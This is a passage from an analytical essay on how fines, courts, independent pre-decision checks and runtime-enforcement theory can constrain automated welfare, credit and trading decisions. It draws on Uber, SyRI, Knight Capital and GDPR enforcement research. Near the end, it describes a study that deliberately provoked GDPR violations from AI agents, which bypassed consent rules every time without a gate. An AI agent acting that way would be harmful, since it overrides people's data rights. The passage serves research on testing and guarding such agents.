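The case for fines rests less on Uber's drivers than on other companies, which can read about the €825 million and hire reviewers. Whether they will is partly a matter of arithmetic. Gary Becker, an economist, argued in 1968 that potential offenders compare what they gain from an offence with the penalty they expect. Allowing for delay, a fine deters a company that thinks like this if

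*p* × *F* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ > *G*

where *p* is the probability of a fine, *F* its size, *t* the number of years until the company pays, *r* the yearly rate at which it discounts future money, and *G* what it gains by breaking the rule, in today's money.

Take an invented delivery company that would save €10 million by letting software dismiss its couriers. It expects a 10% chance of a €200 million fine in six years' time, and discounts at 8% a year. The expected cost of breaking the rule is

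0.10 × €200 million / 1.08⁶ ≈ €12.6 million

This is more than €10 million, so the company hires reviewers. But it doesn't take much to change its mind.

| Chance of a fine | Size of fine | Years until payment | Expected cost today | Cheaper to obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €200 million | 6 | €12.6 million | Yes |
| 5% | €200 million | 6 | €6.3 million | No |
| 10% | €100 million, after appeal | 6 | €6.3 million | No |
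| 10% | €200 million | 12 | €7.9 million | No |
| 30% | €100 million | 2 | €25.7 million | Yes |

The last fine is half the size of the first but deters twice as much, because it is more likely and comes sooner. Regulators tend to get attention for the size of their fines, but they could often achieve more by finding more violations and finishing cases faster.

The probability of being fined is hard to estimate. Enforcement Tracker, a public database, lists 3,039 GDPR fines for all kinds of violations, including 43 in the Netherlands, though its count appears to predate the latest Uber fine. That is a tiny number compared with the millions of organisations that handle personal data in Europe. A big platform with organised and angry drivers runs a far higher risk, and the Dutch data protection authority (AP) has now fined Uber four times.

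Much depends on whether people can find out what happened to them. PersonalData.io helped the French drivers request data about the decisions, and those requests eventually led to the Dutch investigation. The Commission's omnibus would also make it easier for operators to refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded the package would weaken workers' data rights. If so, it would lower *p* without any change to Article 22.

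Delay affects fines in more ways than the formula suggests. Appeals can take many years, and Sterling notes that courts often reduce or overturn large fines. Google lost its final appeal this July over a €4.1 billion fine imposed years earlier, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. But delay can also raise the fine for a fast-growing company. The AP based Uber's fine on its turnover in 2025 rather than in the years of the violations. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that the fine was about 1.85% of that turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%. The same percentage of Uber's 2018 revenue, which was only about $11 billion, would have been a little over $200 million instead of $966 million.

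The formula works poorly for public bodies. If a regulator fined Ruth's agency, the money would move from one public account to another, and the manager who set the threshold would pay none of it. Officials do fear scandal and parliamentary committees, but nobody can quantify that fear.

Even a fine that deters perfectly only influences the operator and doesn't bind it, because the operator can still break the law and pay the fine. Ruth might reasonably not care about this distinction as long as her money arrives, but it starts to matter when an operator calculates that breaking the law is cheaper than complying.

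### How a court stopped SyRI

A court order leaves the operator less choice. The best-known example involves System Risk Indication, or SyRI, which the Dutch government used to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. Under legislation from 2014, public bodies could pool up to 17 categories of data about the residents of an area, including their work, taxes, debts, housing, education and health insurance. The software compared this data with a risk model. Analysts at the labour inspectorate examined the matches and used those that remained to produce risk reports, which identified people for an agency to consider investigating.

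Civil rights groups and two well-known writers took the state to court in 2018, and the country's largest trade union joined them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled in their favour. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that new technology could help. But they found that the SyRI legislation didn't strike a fair balance between that aim and the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They left open whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

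The state's case suffered most from its refusal to disclose the risk model or its indicators, which it justified by saying that people could then adapt their behaviour. The court therefore couldn't check how SyRI worked or whether it discriminated, and people had no way to find out that the software had examined their data. The state acknowledged that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, which made the risk of bias against poor people and migrants harder to dismiss. The court declared that the relevant legislation had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

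The judges stopped the system without reviewing any risk reports or knowing how it worked. Their decision was binding in a way that a fine is not, because the state could not pay and carry on.

The ruling protected people whom SyRI would otherwise have flagged later. It came nearly two years after the claimants went to court and about six years after the law that authorised the system. It also depended on organisations with the money and patience to sue. Ruth, whose rent is due on Friday, could not have brought that case. A judge can act faster by granting an interim order, but only if somebody knows about the problem and asks for one.

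### Duties that apply before launch

The obvious objection to this view is that even if the law always prevails eventually, it can do very little for the people affected before then. Uber's drivers lost income for up to four years while a clear prohibition was in force, and people in the SyRI districts lived with the system until a court ruled on it.

Defenders reply that this objection covers only enforcement, and that much of the law applies before a system makes any decisions. Article 25 of the GDPR requires operators to build in data protection both when they choose how to process data and while they process it. Article 35 requires a written impact assessment before high-risk processing starts. If the assessment shows a high risk that the operator can't reduce, Article 36 requires the operator to consult the regulator, which normally has eight weeks to respond and can ban the processing.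 Article 14 of the EU's AI Act adds a duty to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them.

Some of these duties are getting stronger. The Council's April text would extend Article 25 to companies that process data on an operator's behalf, which often supply the software and know it best. For drivers and couriers, the EU's Platform Work Directive goes further than Article 22 because it allows only a human to suspend or close a worker's account, with no exception for contracts or consent. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

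This is a good answer to the claim that law applies only afterwards, but a weaker one to the drivers, because Articles 25, 35 and 36 applied to Uber from the same day as Article 22. The operator chooses the safeguards, writes the assessment, and can change the system later, as HMRC did with its payroll check. The regulator's eight weeks begin only if the operator asks for advice, so an operator that underestimates the danger, or prefers not to look for it, can launch the system without an outside review.

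## The view that an independent check can be placed before a decision takes effect

An operator can avoid a regulator's review by not asking for approval. That would be much harder if the operator's software needed the outsider's consent for every decision. Suppose Ruth Hale's agency proposed on Monday to suspend her payments, and Friday's payment run could skip her only if an office independent of the agency had approved the suspension. The office would be outside the agency, as a court is, but the decision would have to pass through it before taking effect, as with Fatmi's checkpoint.

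People who favour an independent check agree with the engineers that it has to come before a decision takes effect, and with the lawyers that the operator shouldn't have final authority.

### Sawaf's case against self-governance

Sawaf, writing in May 2026, argues that self-governance is incoherent because governing requires one party to act and another to judge. In his view, a football team that officiates at its own match is not refereeing at all, and drivers who issue their own licences have no licences. A sceptic might answer that a selfie is still a photograph. Sawaf replies that it doesn't matter who takes a photograph, but a referee's ruling depends on authority that the players didn't supply.

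He also argues, more practically, that whatever distorts a system's output will probably distort its own assessment of that output. Even if the self-check were perfect, outsiders would have only the operator's word that it was.

Regulators are independent but can't see inside the automated systems they oversee. Sawaf says they depend on what operators report, so they have nothing to act on until harm has occurred. He blames the field for assuming that nobody can have both access and independence, even though bank supervisors and drug regulators have had both for years.

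His answer is the "judgment layer", which would sit between the system and the people it deals with and receive each output before it took effect. The operator would not be allowed to build, host or maintain it. The layer would apply rules written by governments and work as fast as the system. These conditions exclude most of what companies now sell as governance software. For example, *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy program that is separate from the software agent's reasoning, but that program enforces the policies of the company that installs it.

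Sawaf postpones the hardest question of who would run the layer and who would authorize them. He also leaves out systems that run locally or in isolated settings, so a benefits agency that keeps its model on a closed network could fall outside the proposal. This omission is a problem for his theory because he faults every existing framework for covering only part of the danger.

### When an operator's own check works

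The claim of incoherence is too strong, as Sawaf's own example shows. He cites a March 2026 newspaper report that OpenAI was going ahead with an "adult mode" for ChatGPT although its safety staff had raised the alarm. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority notes that the investors reportedly thought the risks too great for a small commercial gain, so moral objections may not have been the only reason for the decision.

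In September OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). It had planned to release the model in October, but its own researchers raised concerns during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). HMRC's payroll check was also internal, and it saved many families from a wrong suspension while it lasted.

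Sawaf could reply that OpenAI was free to release the model anyway, and that HMRC did move its check. This is a better argument than the one about incoherence, because an operator's own check can stop errors but can't bind the operator.

He also allows an exception that turns out to be large. Self-evaluation can be reliable, he writes, if the evaluator is trivially independent of what it measures, like a thermostat in a room, or if the two fail independently. The payroll check arguably meets the second condition, because travel records and payroll records go wrong for different reasons. The chance that a match leads to a wrong suspension is

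P(match is wrong) × P(check misses it, given that the match is wrong)

Suppose 10% of matches are wrong and the payroll check misses a fifth of those. Then 2% of matches end in a wrong suspension. If the second check instead rereads the same travel file, it will miss nearly all the errors and the figure will stay near 10%.

The calculation is the same whoever runs the check. A check catches errors by using different evidence, so an outside office that relied on the travel file would repeat HMRC's mistakes. A different owner is still useful because the check will continue when the operator runs short of staff.

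### Withholding something the decision needs

If the agency only has to ask for the outside office's opinion, it can ignore the answer. *A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance*, a proposal on a European Commission discussion site, suggests withholding something a decision needs to take effect, such as a decryption key, a signature or a release token. The software can still produce any result, but it has no effect until whoever holds the missing item supplies it.

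With a digital signature, Ruth's case would go like this:

1. The agency's software writes an order to suspend her claim, with the date and the notice she has had.
2. The outside office tests the order against its rules and, if it passes, signs it with a private key, a secret number that never leaves the office.
3. The payment system uses a matching public key to confirm that the office signed exactly this order. If anyone has altered the date or the name, the test fails.
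4. Without a valid signature, the payment goes out on Friday.

Fatmi's checkpoint also issues signed tokens, but the agency could own the checkpoint and its keys. If someone outside the agency holds the key, a manager at the agency can no longer approve the suspension alone. He could still have the payment software rewritten to skip the signature check, so someone outside the agency has to control that check as well. A bank that pays Ruth under a standing instruction could do this.

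The standing instruction also matters because withholding a key only blocks actions. Without that instruction, the agency could suspend payments by not sending them, which requires no signature. The scheme protects Ruth only if payments continue by default and stopping them requires an action.

An independent check is harder to apply to credit decisions. The proposal lists a credit denial among the effects that a missing key could hold back, but a bank can deny credit by doing nothing. Even if an outside body stopped the refusal letter, the applicant would still have no loan.

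### How securities markets do it

Stock exchanges already stop automated decisions made by other people's systems. On 6 November 2026 the Korea Exchange halted trading in the shares on its main index for 20 minutes after the index fell more than 8% from the previous close. It was the exchange's tenth such halt of the year, according to The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The halt bound everyone who wanted to trade next, whether or not they agreed to it, but it did not reverse the sales that had already pushed the index down.

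American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day before 3:25 p.m., and again if it falls 13% before then. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors, also describes a control on individual shares. Nobody can trade a share outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, and if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

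Another American check applies to each order before it reaches an exchange. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to exchanges under the broker's identity, without any filter. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) works out what could happen if a customer's program went wrong and nobody noticed for two minutes:

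1,000 orders a second × 120 seconds × 300 shares × $20 = $720 million

Under the rule, a broker must automatically reject any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has an implausible price or size, or looks like a duplicate. It must also block orders for securities the customer may not trade. It must count orders toward its limits when it sends them, because waiting until someone accepts them could be too late.

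The SEC leaves these checks to the broker, which must keep them under its "direct and exclusive control". The SEC wrote that a customer who ran them would "in effect" be "policing itself", an argument Sawaf made about sixteen years later. Brokers can use other firms' software if those firms are independent of the customer. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, they can also pass some of the regulatory checks to a client that is itself a broker, but only if the client is better placed to make them and isn't trading for its own account.

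Some firms wanted the exchanges to run the checks, because an exchange would treat every order alike. The SEC let exchanges add their own checks but kept the duty on brokers, who are responsible for every order sent under their names and carry the immediate financial risk. When a hedge fund trades through a broker, each order must therefore pass a check that the fund does not control, at full market speed. This is a closer precedent for Sawaf's layer than the audits and drug approvals he cites, which he admits work far more slowly. But the rule also covers a broker's own trading, where the broker checks its own orders.

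### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, used a program called an order router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router malfunctioned on 1 August 2012, when the market access rule was already in force. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

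In late July a technician had copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. That server still held the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of Power Peg that counted how many shares an order had already obtained, and had never retested the rest. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. When the market opened, the eighth server therefore ran Power Peg on customers' orders and, without the count, kept trading after those orders had been filled.

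Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares, in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It lost over $460 million.

Knight had many checks, but most came before the router, where the orders were still correct. No check compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. Senior staff watched the positions grow on the firm's main risk monitor, which couldn't stop an order, sent no alerts and didn't display the limits. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them.

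Staff had no rule about when to disconnect the router, so they tried to repair it while it traded. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then malfunctioned too.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an outside consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first under the rule, according to an SEC press release (2013). Before the accident, the firm's reviewers had concluded that it complied with the rule. They had listed the existing checks and confirmed that these worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router itself failed.

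This is good evidence for Sawaf's point about shared blind spots, especially since Knight's own money was at risk, which gave it a strong reason to look hard. It is weaker evidence that someone else has to own the gate, because a crude cap on orders leaving the router would have prevented most of the damage even if Knight had owned it. An exchange could have applied a cap without knowing what Power Peg was, though it would have seen only the orders sent to it. The case also shows that a legal duty to install a gate does not guarantee that one is in place.

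### From share orders to benefits and loans

A broker's program can compare an order with a price limit because the limit is a number. Deciding whether a refusal is fair takes judgment, even if another institution makes the decision. For anything beyond simple tests such as the notice period, the outside office would need its own evidence and staff, and any check, whoever owns it, is limited in what it can decide in advance.

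The trading halt may be the more useful model because it requires no judgment about any individual. Suppose an agency normally suspends 200 claims a week. An outside office could block further suspensions once a week's total reached 600, until somebody had looked at a sample. Such a limit might well have interrupted HMRC's full rollout early.

A surge isn't always a mistake, though. The Korean shares fell because investors worried that the American midterm elections would slow the building of AI data centres, and the exchange halted trading just as it would have for a software fault. A halt only gives somebody time to find out whether something has gone wrong. A halt triggered by a surge would also fail to stop a system that wrongly suspended a steady 50 people a week for years.

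The incentives don't carry over either. The SEC made brokers responsible for the check partly because a bad order can ruin them. When an agency wrongly suspends a benefit, the claimant bears the loss, and a bank that wrongly refuses a loan loses only some interest. A legislature could create a similar incentive by making the outside office compensate people for wrongful suspensions it had allowed. The office might then refuse to allow any suspensions, which probably wouldn't hurt claimants like Ruth but would leave taxpayers funding benefits that should have been suspended.

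### Who checks the checker

Amberg (2026), in *Frontier Questions 001*, points out that software governing other software can also contain errors and that organisations may configure it differently. Somebody should therefore verify it, and presumably somebody else should verify whoever does so. Remy Wehrung, commenting on Amberg's post, warns of an infinite regress and recommends treating such programs like any other critical software, using security engineers' existing testing standards.

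The regress is less of a problem if each checker is simpler than what it checks. Nobody can fully test a model trained on years of claims, but a competent programmer needs only an afternoon to test a program that counts 28 days. The outside office could also submit fake suspensions that break the rules and see whether the program refuses them. Such tests are more useful than a signature. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American brokers' self-regulatory body, brokers' periodic tests are meant to support the chief executive's yearly certificate under the market access rule. Knight's chief executive signed his in March 2012, five months before the accident, and it certified only that the firm had "processes".

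Delay is a weaker objection to checking a suspension planned days ahead than to checking share trades, where milliseconds are worth money. A wait would do more harm if the office also had to approve payments, such as an advance for someone who can't buy food.

Then there is the danger of relying on one key-holder. In a comment under *A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance*, Wehrung describes a central authority as an ideal target for hackers, lobbyists and foreign governments, and asks who would own it and pay for it. He would move the keys to a ledger shared among many institutions. A simpler remedy is to give keys to three offices and require any two signatures. If each office is available 99% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that at least two are available is

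0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 99.97%

One corrupt or hacked office could no longer approve a suspension by itself. But if all three offices ran the same faulty program, they would make the same errors. There is also no way of distributing the keys that would determine who writes the rules.

An outside approval could also blur liability. If Ruth complained, the agency would say that the office had signed, and the office would say that it had only counted the days. The SEC anticipated this problem by keeping a broker fully responsible for its checks when it uses another firm's software, and responsible overall even after it passes a check to a client. A welfare law could likewise provide that a signature means only that the order broke none of the listed rules, and that the agency must still answer for whether the suspension was right. Officials would have to avoid treating the signature as proof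 that the suspension was right, which may be difficult in a busy department.

### When the check itself breaks

The outside office will eventually lose power. When it does, its check will either block every decision until the power returns (fail closed) or let every decision through (fail open). The proposal on the Commission's site calls for checks to fail closed, which is sensible for share orders and suspensions but not for everything an agency or a bank does.

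| Action awaiting approval | If the check fails closed | If the check fails open |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an order to buy shares | The trader may miss a good price | A faulty program can flood the market |
| Suspending Ruth's benefit | She gets her money, perhaps wrongly | She may be unable to pay the rent |
| Paying an advance to a new claimant | The claimant waits with nothing | A fraudster may receive the money |
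| Refusing a loan | The applicant gets no answer and no loan | The applicant gets a refusal, perhaps a wrong one |

An office that approved both suspensions and advances would therefore need different settings for each. For suspensions, the cost of failing closed is modest. If a week's outage held up 200 suspensions of £100 a week, the agency would pay out at most £20,000 more than it intended, and it could try to recover some of that later.

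Whether the check fails open or closed also affects how hard people try to keep it running. If it fails open, decisions take effect unchecked while it is broken, so an agency that finds the check a nuisance has little reason to hurry the repair. If it fails closed, the agency can't suspend anyone until the check works again, which gives it a reason to hurry the repair.

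## Which rules can be enforced before a decision takes effect

An outside office that can block any suspension still has to know when to do so. A program can count the days since a notice went out, but checking many of the rules that protect claimants takes more than counting. Fred Schneider, David Basin and other computer scientists have worked out which rules a checker can enforce by watching a system and stepping in. Their results depend only on what the checker can see and do, so they apply whether Ruth Hale's agency or an outside office runs the check.

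### What a gate can enforce by halting a system

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered the simplest kind of gate. It watches each step a program is about to take and halts the program if the step would break a rule. The gate has a record of what the program has done, but no information about what it will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider shows that such a gate can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

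- Whether a history breaks the rule depends on that history alone.
- Once a history has broken the rule, no later step can put it right. The gate can't let a bad step through in the hope of a remedy, because the program might stop before the remedy comes.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are safety properties. If *P* is the set of histories that a rule allows, the rule is a safety property when

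any history outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*

"Safety property" is a technical term that has little to do with safety in the ordinary sense. For example, the rule "The agency never suspends anyone on a Tuesday" doesn't protect anyone in particular, but it is still a safety property.

"No suspension without notice and 14 days' wait" is a safety property too. If the agency suspends Ruth nine days after writing to her, the record up to that moment already violates the rule, and nothing the agency does later can change that. The gate only has to store the date of the notice and block any suspension until 14 days after it.

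By contrast, no finite record can show a violation of the rule "The agency must eventually decide every claim", because however long Ruth has waited, the agency could still decide tomorrow. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A gate can stop the seller from doing anything except serving the customer, but he can still do nothing. This limitation is serious in welfare and credit, where people often suffer because an agency or a bank fails to act.

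Some rules can't be enforced before a decision takes effect because one history isn't enough to judge whether they were broken. Suppose the law forbids the agency to let nationality influence a suspension. Ruth's record may show her nationality and her suspension, but it doesn't show whether the agency would have suspended an otherwise identical claimant of another nationality. Schneider makes this argument about rules on the flow of information. A gate could instead enforce a stricter rule, such as never giving the model anyone's nationality, although addresses and travel records may reveal it. Fairness between groups is a separate problem because it depends on many people's cases.

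Gates also combine easily. If a suspension has to pass several gates, it has to satisfy all their rules, so one public body could own the gate for notice and another the gate for data protection.

### Holding actions back and adding new ones

Halting the agency's whole computer because of one bad suspension would also stop payments to everybody else. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies gates that can drop a single action, insert an extra one, or do both while the system keeps running.

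They require a gate to be sound, meaning that nothing it lets through breaks the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves permitted behaviour alone. Soundness is easy to achieve without transparency. A gate that blocked every suspension would never let through a suspension without notice, but it would also keep money going to people who have no right to it.

A gate that can edit a system's actions can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. For example, a rule might require that every suspension eventually be followed by a letter giving reasons. A gate that can only halt the system has no good moment to act, because the letter might still come. A gate that can hold actions back can delay the suspension until the software produces the letter, and then release both.

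This is transparent only if the delay doesn't matter. If the agency orders the suspension on Monday, the letter is ready on Wednesday and the payment run is on Friday, the gate has made no noticeable difference. Ligatti and colleagues therefore distinguish precise enforcement, where permitted actions go through without delay, from effective enforcement, where the result only has to be equivalent.

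Some actions can't wait unseen. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, quote an example from Ligatti's later work. A gate can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide not to have sent it. Khoury and Hallé sort actions by whether a gate can block them and whether it can cause them. For an outside office that holds a key to Ruth's agency's suspensions, the sorting might look like this:

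| Event | Can the office block it? | Can the office cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency suspends a claim | Yes | No |
| The agency pays a claimant | Only if payments need its signature too | Only if it can draw on the agency's money |
| An order waits an extra day | No, if the agency chooses to wait | Yes |
| A claim arrives | No | No |
| A day passes | No | No |

### Why blocking cannot enforce a deadline

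The last row rules out enforcing deadlines, which matter a great deal to claimants. "Every claim paid within 30 days" is a safety property, because a claim still unpaid on the thirty-first day has broken the rule and no later payment can undo that. Schneider had already noticed that his kind of gate could not enforce such a rule, since it can stop a program but cannot stop time from passing.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this observation into an exact theory. They divide actions into controllable ones, which the gate can prevent, and only observable ones, which it can see but not prevent. Let *P* again be the histories the rule allows, and let *A* be the histories the gate lets through. Leaving out some technicalities about histories that never end, the rule is enforceable if somebody can build a gate such that:

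1. The gate always reaches an answer.
2. The gate never refuses an observable action. If a history is in *A*, then the same history followed by an observable action is also in *A*.
3. *A* = *P*. The gate lets through nothing the rule forbids (soundness) and everything it allows (transparency).
4. The empty history is in *A*, so the system starts without having broken the rule.

Suppose Ruth claims and 30 days go by without a payment. The agency hasn't broken the rule yet, because it could still pay her before another day passes. This history is therefore in *P* and, by the third condition, in *A*. The gate can't stop another day from passing, so by the second condition the history with that day added is also in *A*. But it isn't in *P*, because Ruth has now waited too long. *A* and *P* differ, which contradicts the third condition, so nobody can build the gate.

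A faster computer, better information or earlier action wouldn't help the office enforce the payment deadline. If the office froze the agency's systems on day 29, the deadline would still have passed by day 31, and the freeze would make the agency even less likely to pay.

Basin and colleagues prove that a rule is enforceable exactly when three conditions hold: every violation happens at an action the gate can block, a program can always determine whether the history so far is acceptable, and a system that has done nothing has not broken the rule. For simple rules about dates and notices, the program only reads a record of what has happened, so it doesn't need to make the predictions that Rice's theorem rules out.

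A computer can determine in advance whether a rule is enforceable if a machine with a fixed number of states can track the rule. The work may grow very quickly with the size of the rule, and time limits make it worse. For a richer class of rules, which require the machine to have an unlimited stack of memory as well, no method works in every case. An agency's notice rules are probably small enough that neither problem matters.

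Schneider suggests partly solving the problem of deadlines by counting the system's steps instead of seconds. A rule could require the agency to pay Ruth before it processes another 1,000 claims, and the gate can enforce that by refusing claim 1,001. A kinder version would forbid new suspensions while any claim is more than 30 days old, so that the block harms only the agency. Neither rule guarantees that Ruth gets her money on time, but both give the agency a reason to hurry.

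### When the gate can make the payment

A gate that can cause actions can meet a deadline by itself. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) presents WhyEnf, a program that does this for the right to have personal data erased. In the paper's version of the rule, an organisation has 30 days after a request to delete the data. If the deadline is close and the organisation hasn't deleted the data, WhyEnf orders the deletion.

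The two benefit rules look like this in a simplified form of the logic it uses:

ALWAYS (suspend(*c*) IMPLIES, 14 or more days earlier, notice(*c*))

ALWAYS (claim(*c*) IMPLIES, within the next 30 days, pay(*c*))

To enforce the rule about notice, a gate looks back through the record and blocks a suspension if necessary. To enforce the rule about payment, it has to look ahead and be able to make the payment. The gate must also be quick enough to act between one tick of the clock and the next:

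*t* > *s* + 2*m* + *g*

where *t* is the time between ticks, *s* the longest the system takes to report events and carry out instructions, *m* the longest a message takes to travel between system and gate, and *g* the gate's slowest response. If these delays are 10, 2 and 5 seconds, the total is 19 seconds. A benefits clock that ticks once a day leaves 86,400.

So the deadline for payments is enforceable if the outside office can spend the agency's money. That's a much bigger power than refusing a signature. The office would pay even if the agency had left the claim undecided because Ruth hadn't proved her identity, or because somebody else had claimed in her name. A legislature might still accept this, perhaps by making such payments provisional, since it would move the burden of delay from claimants to the agency. But the legislature would then be deciding who should bear the risk of a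 wrong payment, and it can't settle that question with a theory of gates.

### Judgments that the record doesn't contain

"Suspend only where fraud is likely" has no deadline, a suspension without good grounds is a definite event, and the gate can block suspensions. But the gate also has to distinguish suspensions that have good grounds from those that don't, and Ruth's file doesn't contain the information needed to do that. Ligatti and colleagues list among the limits of their theory that a gate may fail when a rule depends on facts hidden from it.

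The file does contain a score of 0.83. If the score were a reliable probability, the gate could check that it was high enough, but it would then be enforcing a different rule, "suspend only where the model gives a high score". If the model had learned from wrongly marked claims, the gate would repeat the model's errors. The gate could satisfy the original rule with certainty only by blocking every suspension.

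It is more useful to enforce a step that makes mistakes less likely. A gate can enforce the rule "No suspension until somebody has checked payroll records and found no job in Britain", as long as it has access to the result of the check. An outside gate with this rule would have prevented HMRC from moving its payroll check to the end of the process. Some people with no job would still have lost child benefit wrongly, but the gate would have protected those whose payroll records showed a job in Britain.

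### Turning the GDPR into rules for a gate

*Enforcing the GDPR* (2023), a paper by researchers at ETH Zurich, presented the first enforceable version of a core set of GDPR provisions, centred on people's rights over their data, and tested it in three web applications. The extra work for developers and the loss of speed were both modest.

Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, tried to follow the text of the law more closely. They set four requirements, which would apply to the notice rule as follows:

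| Requirement | What it means for the notice rule | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is enforceable | The gate can prevent every early suspension, ideally without blocking any others | A program such as WhyEnf |
| The system is connected properly | The payment software reports every notice and suspension, and obeys a refusal | An engineer |
| The rule is faithful to the law | "Notice" means the same in the program as in the legislation | A lawyer, with an engineer's help |
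| People can understand the rule | Lawyers and engineers can both read it after some training | Both |

Only the first of these can be proved automatically. The others can easily go wrong, as the formula for the notice rule above shows. It requires a notice 14 or more days before the suspension, but it doesn't require the notice to be about that suspension. If the agency had written to Ruth three years ago about something else, the gate would let it stop her money today without further notice. A programmer can fix this by adding a reference number and an expiry date, but only after somebody spots the mistake.

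The researchers found a similar mistake in DAPRECO, an earlier project that had turned most of the GDPR into more than 900 formulas. Legal experts had checked a small portion of them. One of these covered Article 7(1), under which an organisation that relies on consent must be able to show that the person gave it. The formula imposed this duty only when the consent and the use of the data happened at the same moment, so the duty did not apply if someone consented on Monday and the organisation used their data on Tuesday.

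Hublet and colleagues corrected the formula to cover consent given at any earlier time. They then used WhyEnf to confirm that a gate could enforce it by blocking any use of data for which the system couldn't show consent. They think the experts missed the error partly because the notation handled time in a complicated way and partly because nobody had precisely defined each term.

Their own study was preliminary and involved no lawyers. They worked through the provisions of seven articles that DAPRECO covered, but Article 22, which governs automated decisions, wasn't among them. The gate for Article 7(1) also relies on the system to report that it can demonstrate consent. If that report is false, the gate will still approve the use of the data. Sawaf's complaint that regulators depend on what operators tell them applies to this gate too.

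Later work has mostly dealt with practical difficulties. Hublet, Basin and colleagues address the gap between the abstract events in a rule and the concrete actions of a system in *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (2025). In Ruth's agency, for example, developers would have to make sure that cutting an award to zero counts as a suspension. In *Refinement of Legal Specifications in the Lex Programming Language* (2025), Degelo extended Lex, a language for writing legal rules in readable form, so that people can write a general version of a law once and adapt it to each system. He tried it with the EU's ePrivacy Directive and a ticket-selling platform.

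*Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025) introduced EnfGuard, a faster program whose rules can include totals and other calculations over many events. A gate needs totals to enforce a limit such as 600 suspensions a week.

### A test with software agents

Benefit systems record notices and payments in fixed fields, but a software agent that talks to customers may reveal personal data in the middle of a sentence. Kahani, Barati and Addae built C-Trace, a gate for such agents that checks every message and every tool use against four GDPR principles: consent, use only for declared purposes, collecting only necessary data, and erasure (*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, 2026).

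In one example, an agent works for an online shop. A customer tells it that she agreed yesterday to receive marketing and asks it to sign her up. Without a gate, the agent sends her a marketing email. C-Trace checks for an entry from the shop's consent form and blocks the email when it finds none, because a customer's claim in a chat doesn't count as a record of consent.

The researchers tested C-Trace on four agents and tried to provoke violations in 400 conversations with each. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, an old, small model, and the researchers set them up not to refuse requests. In the shop, every attempt to get around the consent rule succeeded without a gate. A commercial-grade filter for personal data let 98% of these attempts through because it checked each message separately and kept no record of consent. C-Trace let none through in any of the four settings and blocked no legitimate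 requests. Applying the rules took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event.

For a gate like C-Trace, labelling the conversation correctly is harder than applying the law to it. Its perfect score depends on perfect labels, because it has to recognise that text contains an address or a date of birth before it can apply a rule. When Kahani and colleagues made it miss 10% of these labels at random, up to 12% of violations of a given type got through. When it missed half of them, up to 60% did. In a separate test, they added wrong labels at a rate of 10%, and C-Trace raised false alarms on up to 16% of legitimate traffic.

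Even the GDPR wasn't entirely clear. When the researchers gave its text to another run of the same model and asked whether violations had occurred, the model agreed with their own test in 99% of cases about unnecessary data but only 71% of cases about consent. They describe their rules as "one reasonable reading" of the GDPR.

The high agreement about unnecessary data is less impressive than it looks, because C-Trace only checks data against a list. The GDPR requires organisations to collect only what is necessary for their purpose, which is a matter of judgment. The shop's list for customer support contains an email address and an order number, and the gate blocks anything else. If the shop added dates of birth to the list, the gate would let the agent collect them, even if customer support didn't need them.

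### Open-ended standards

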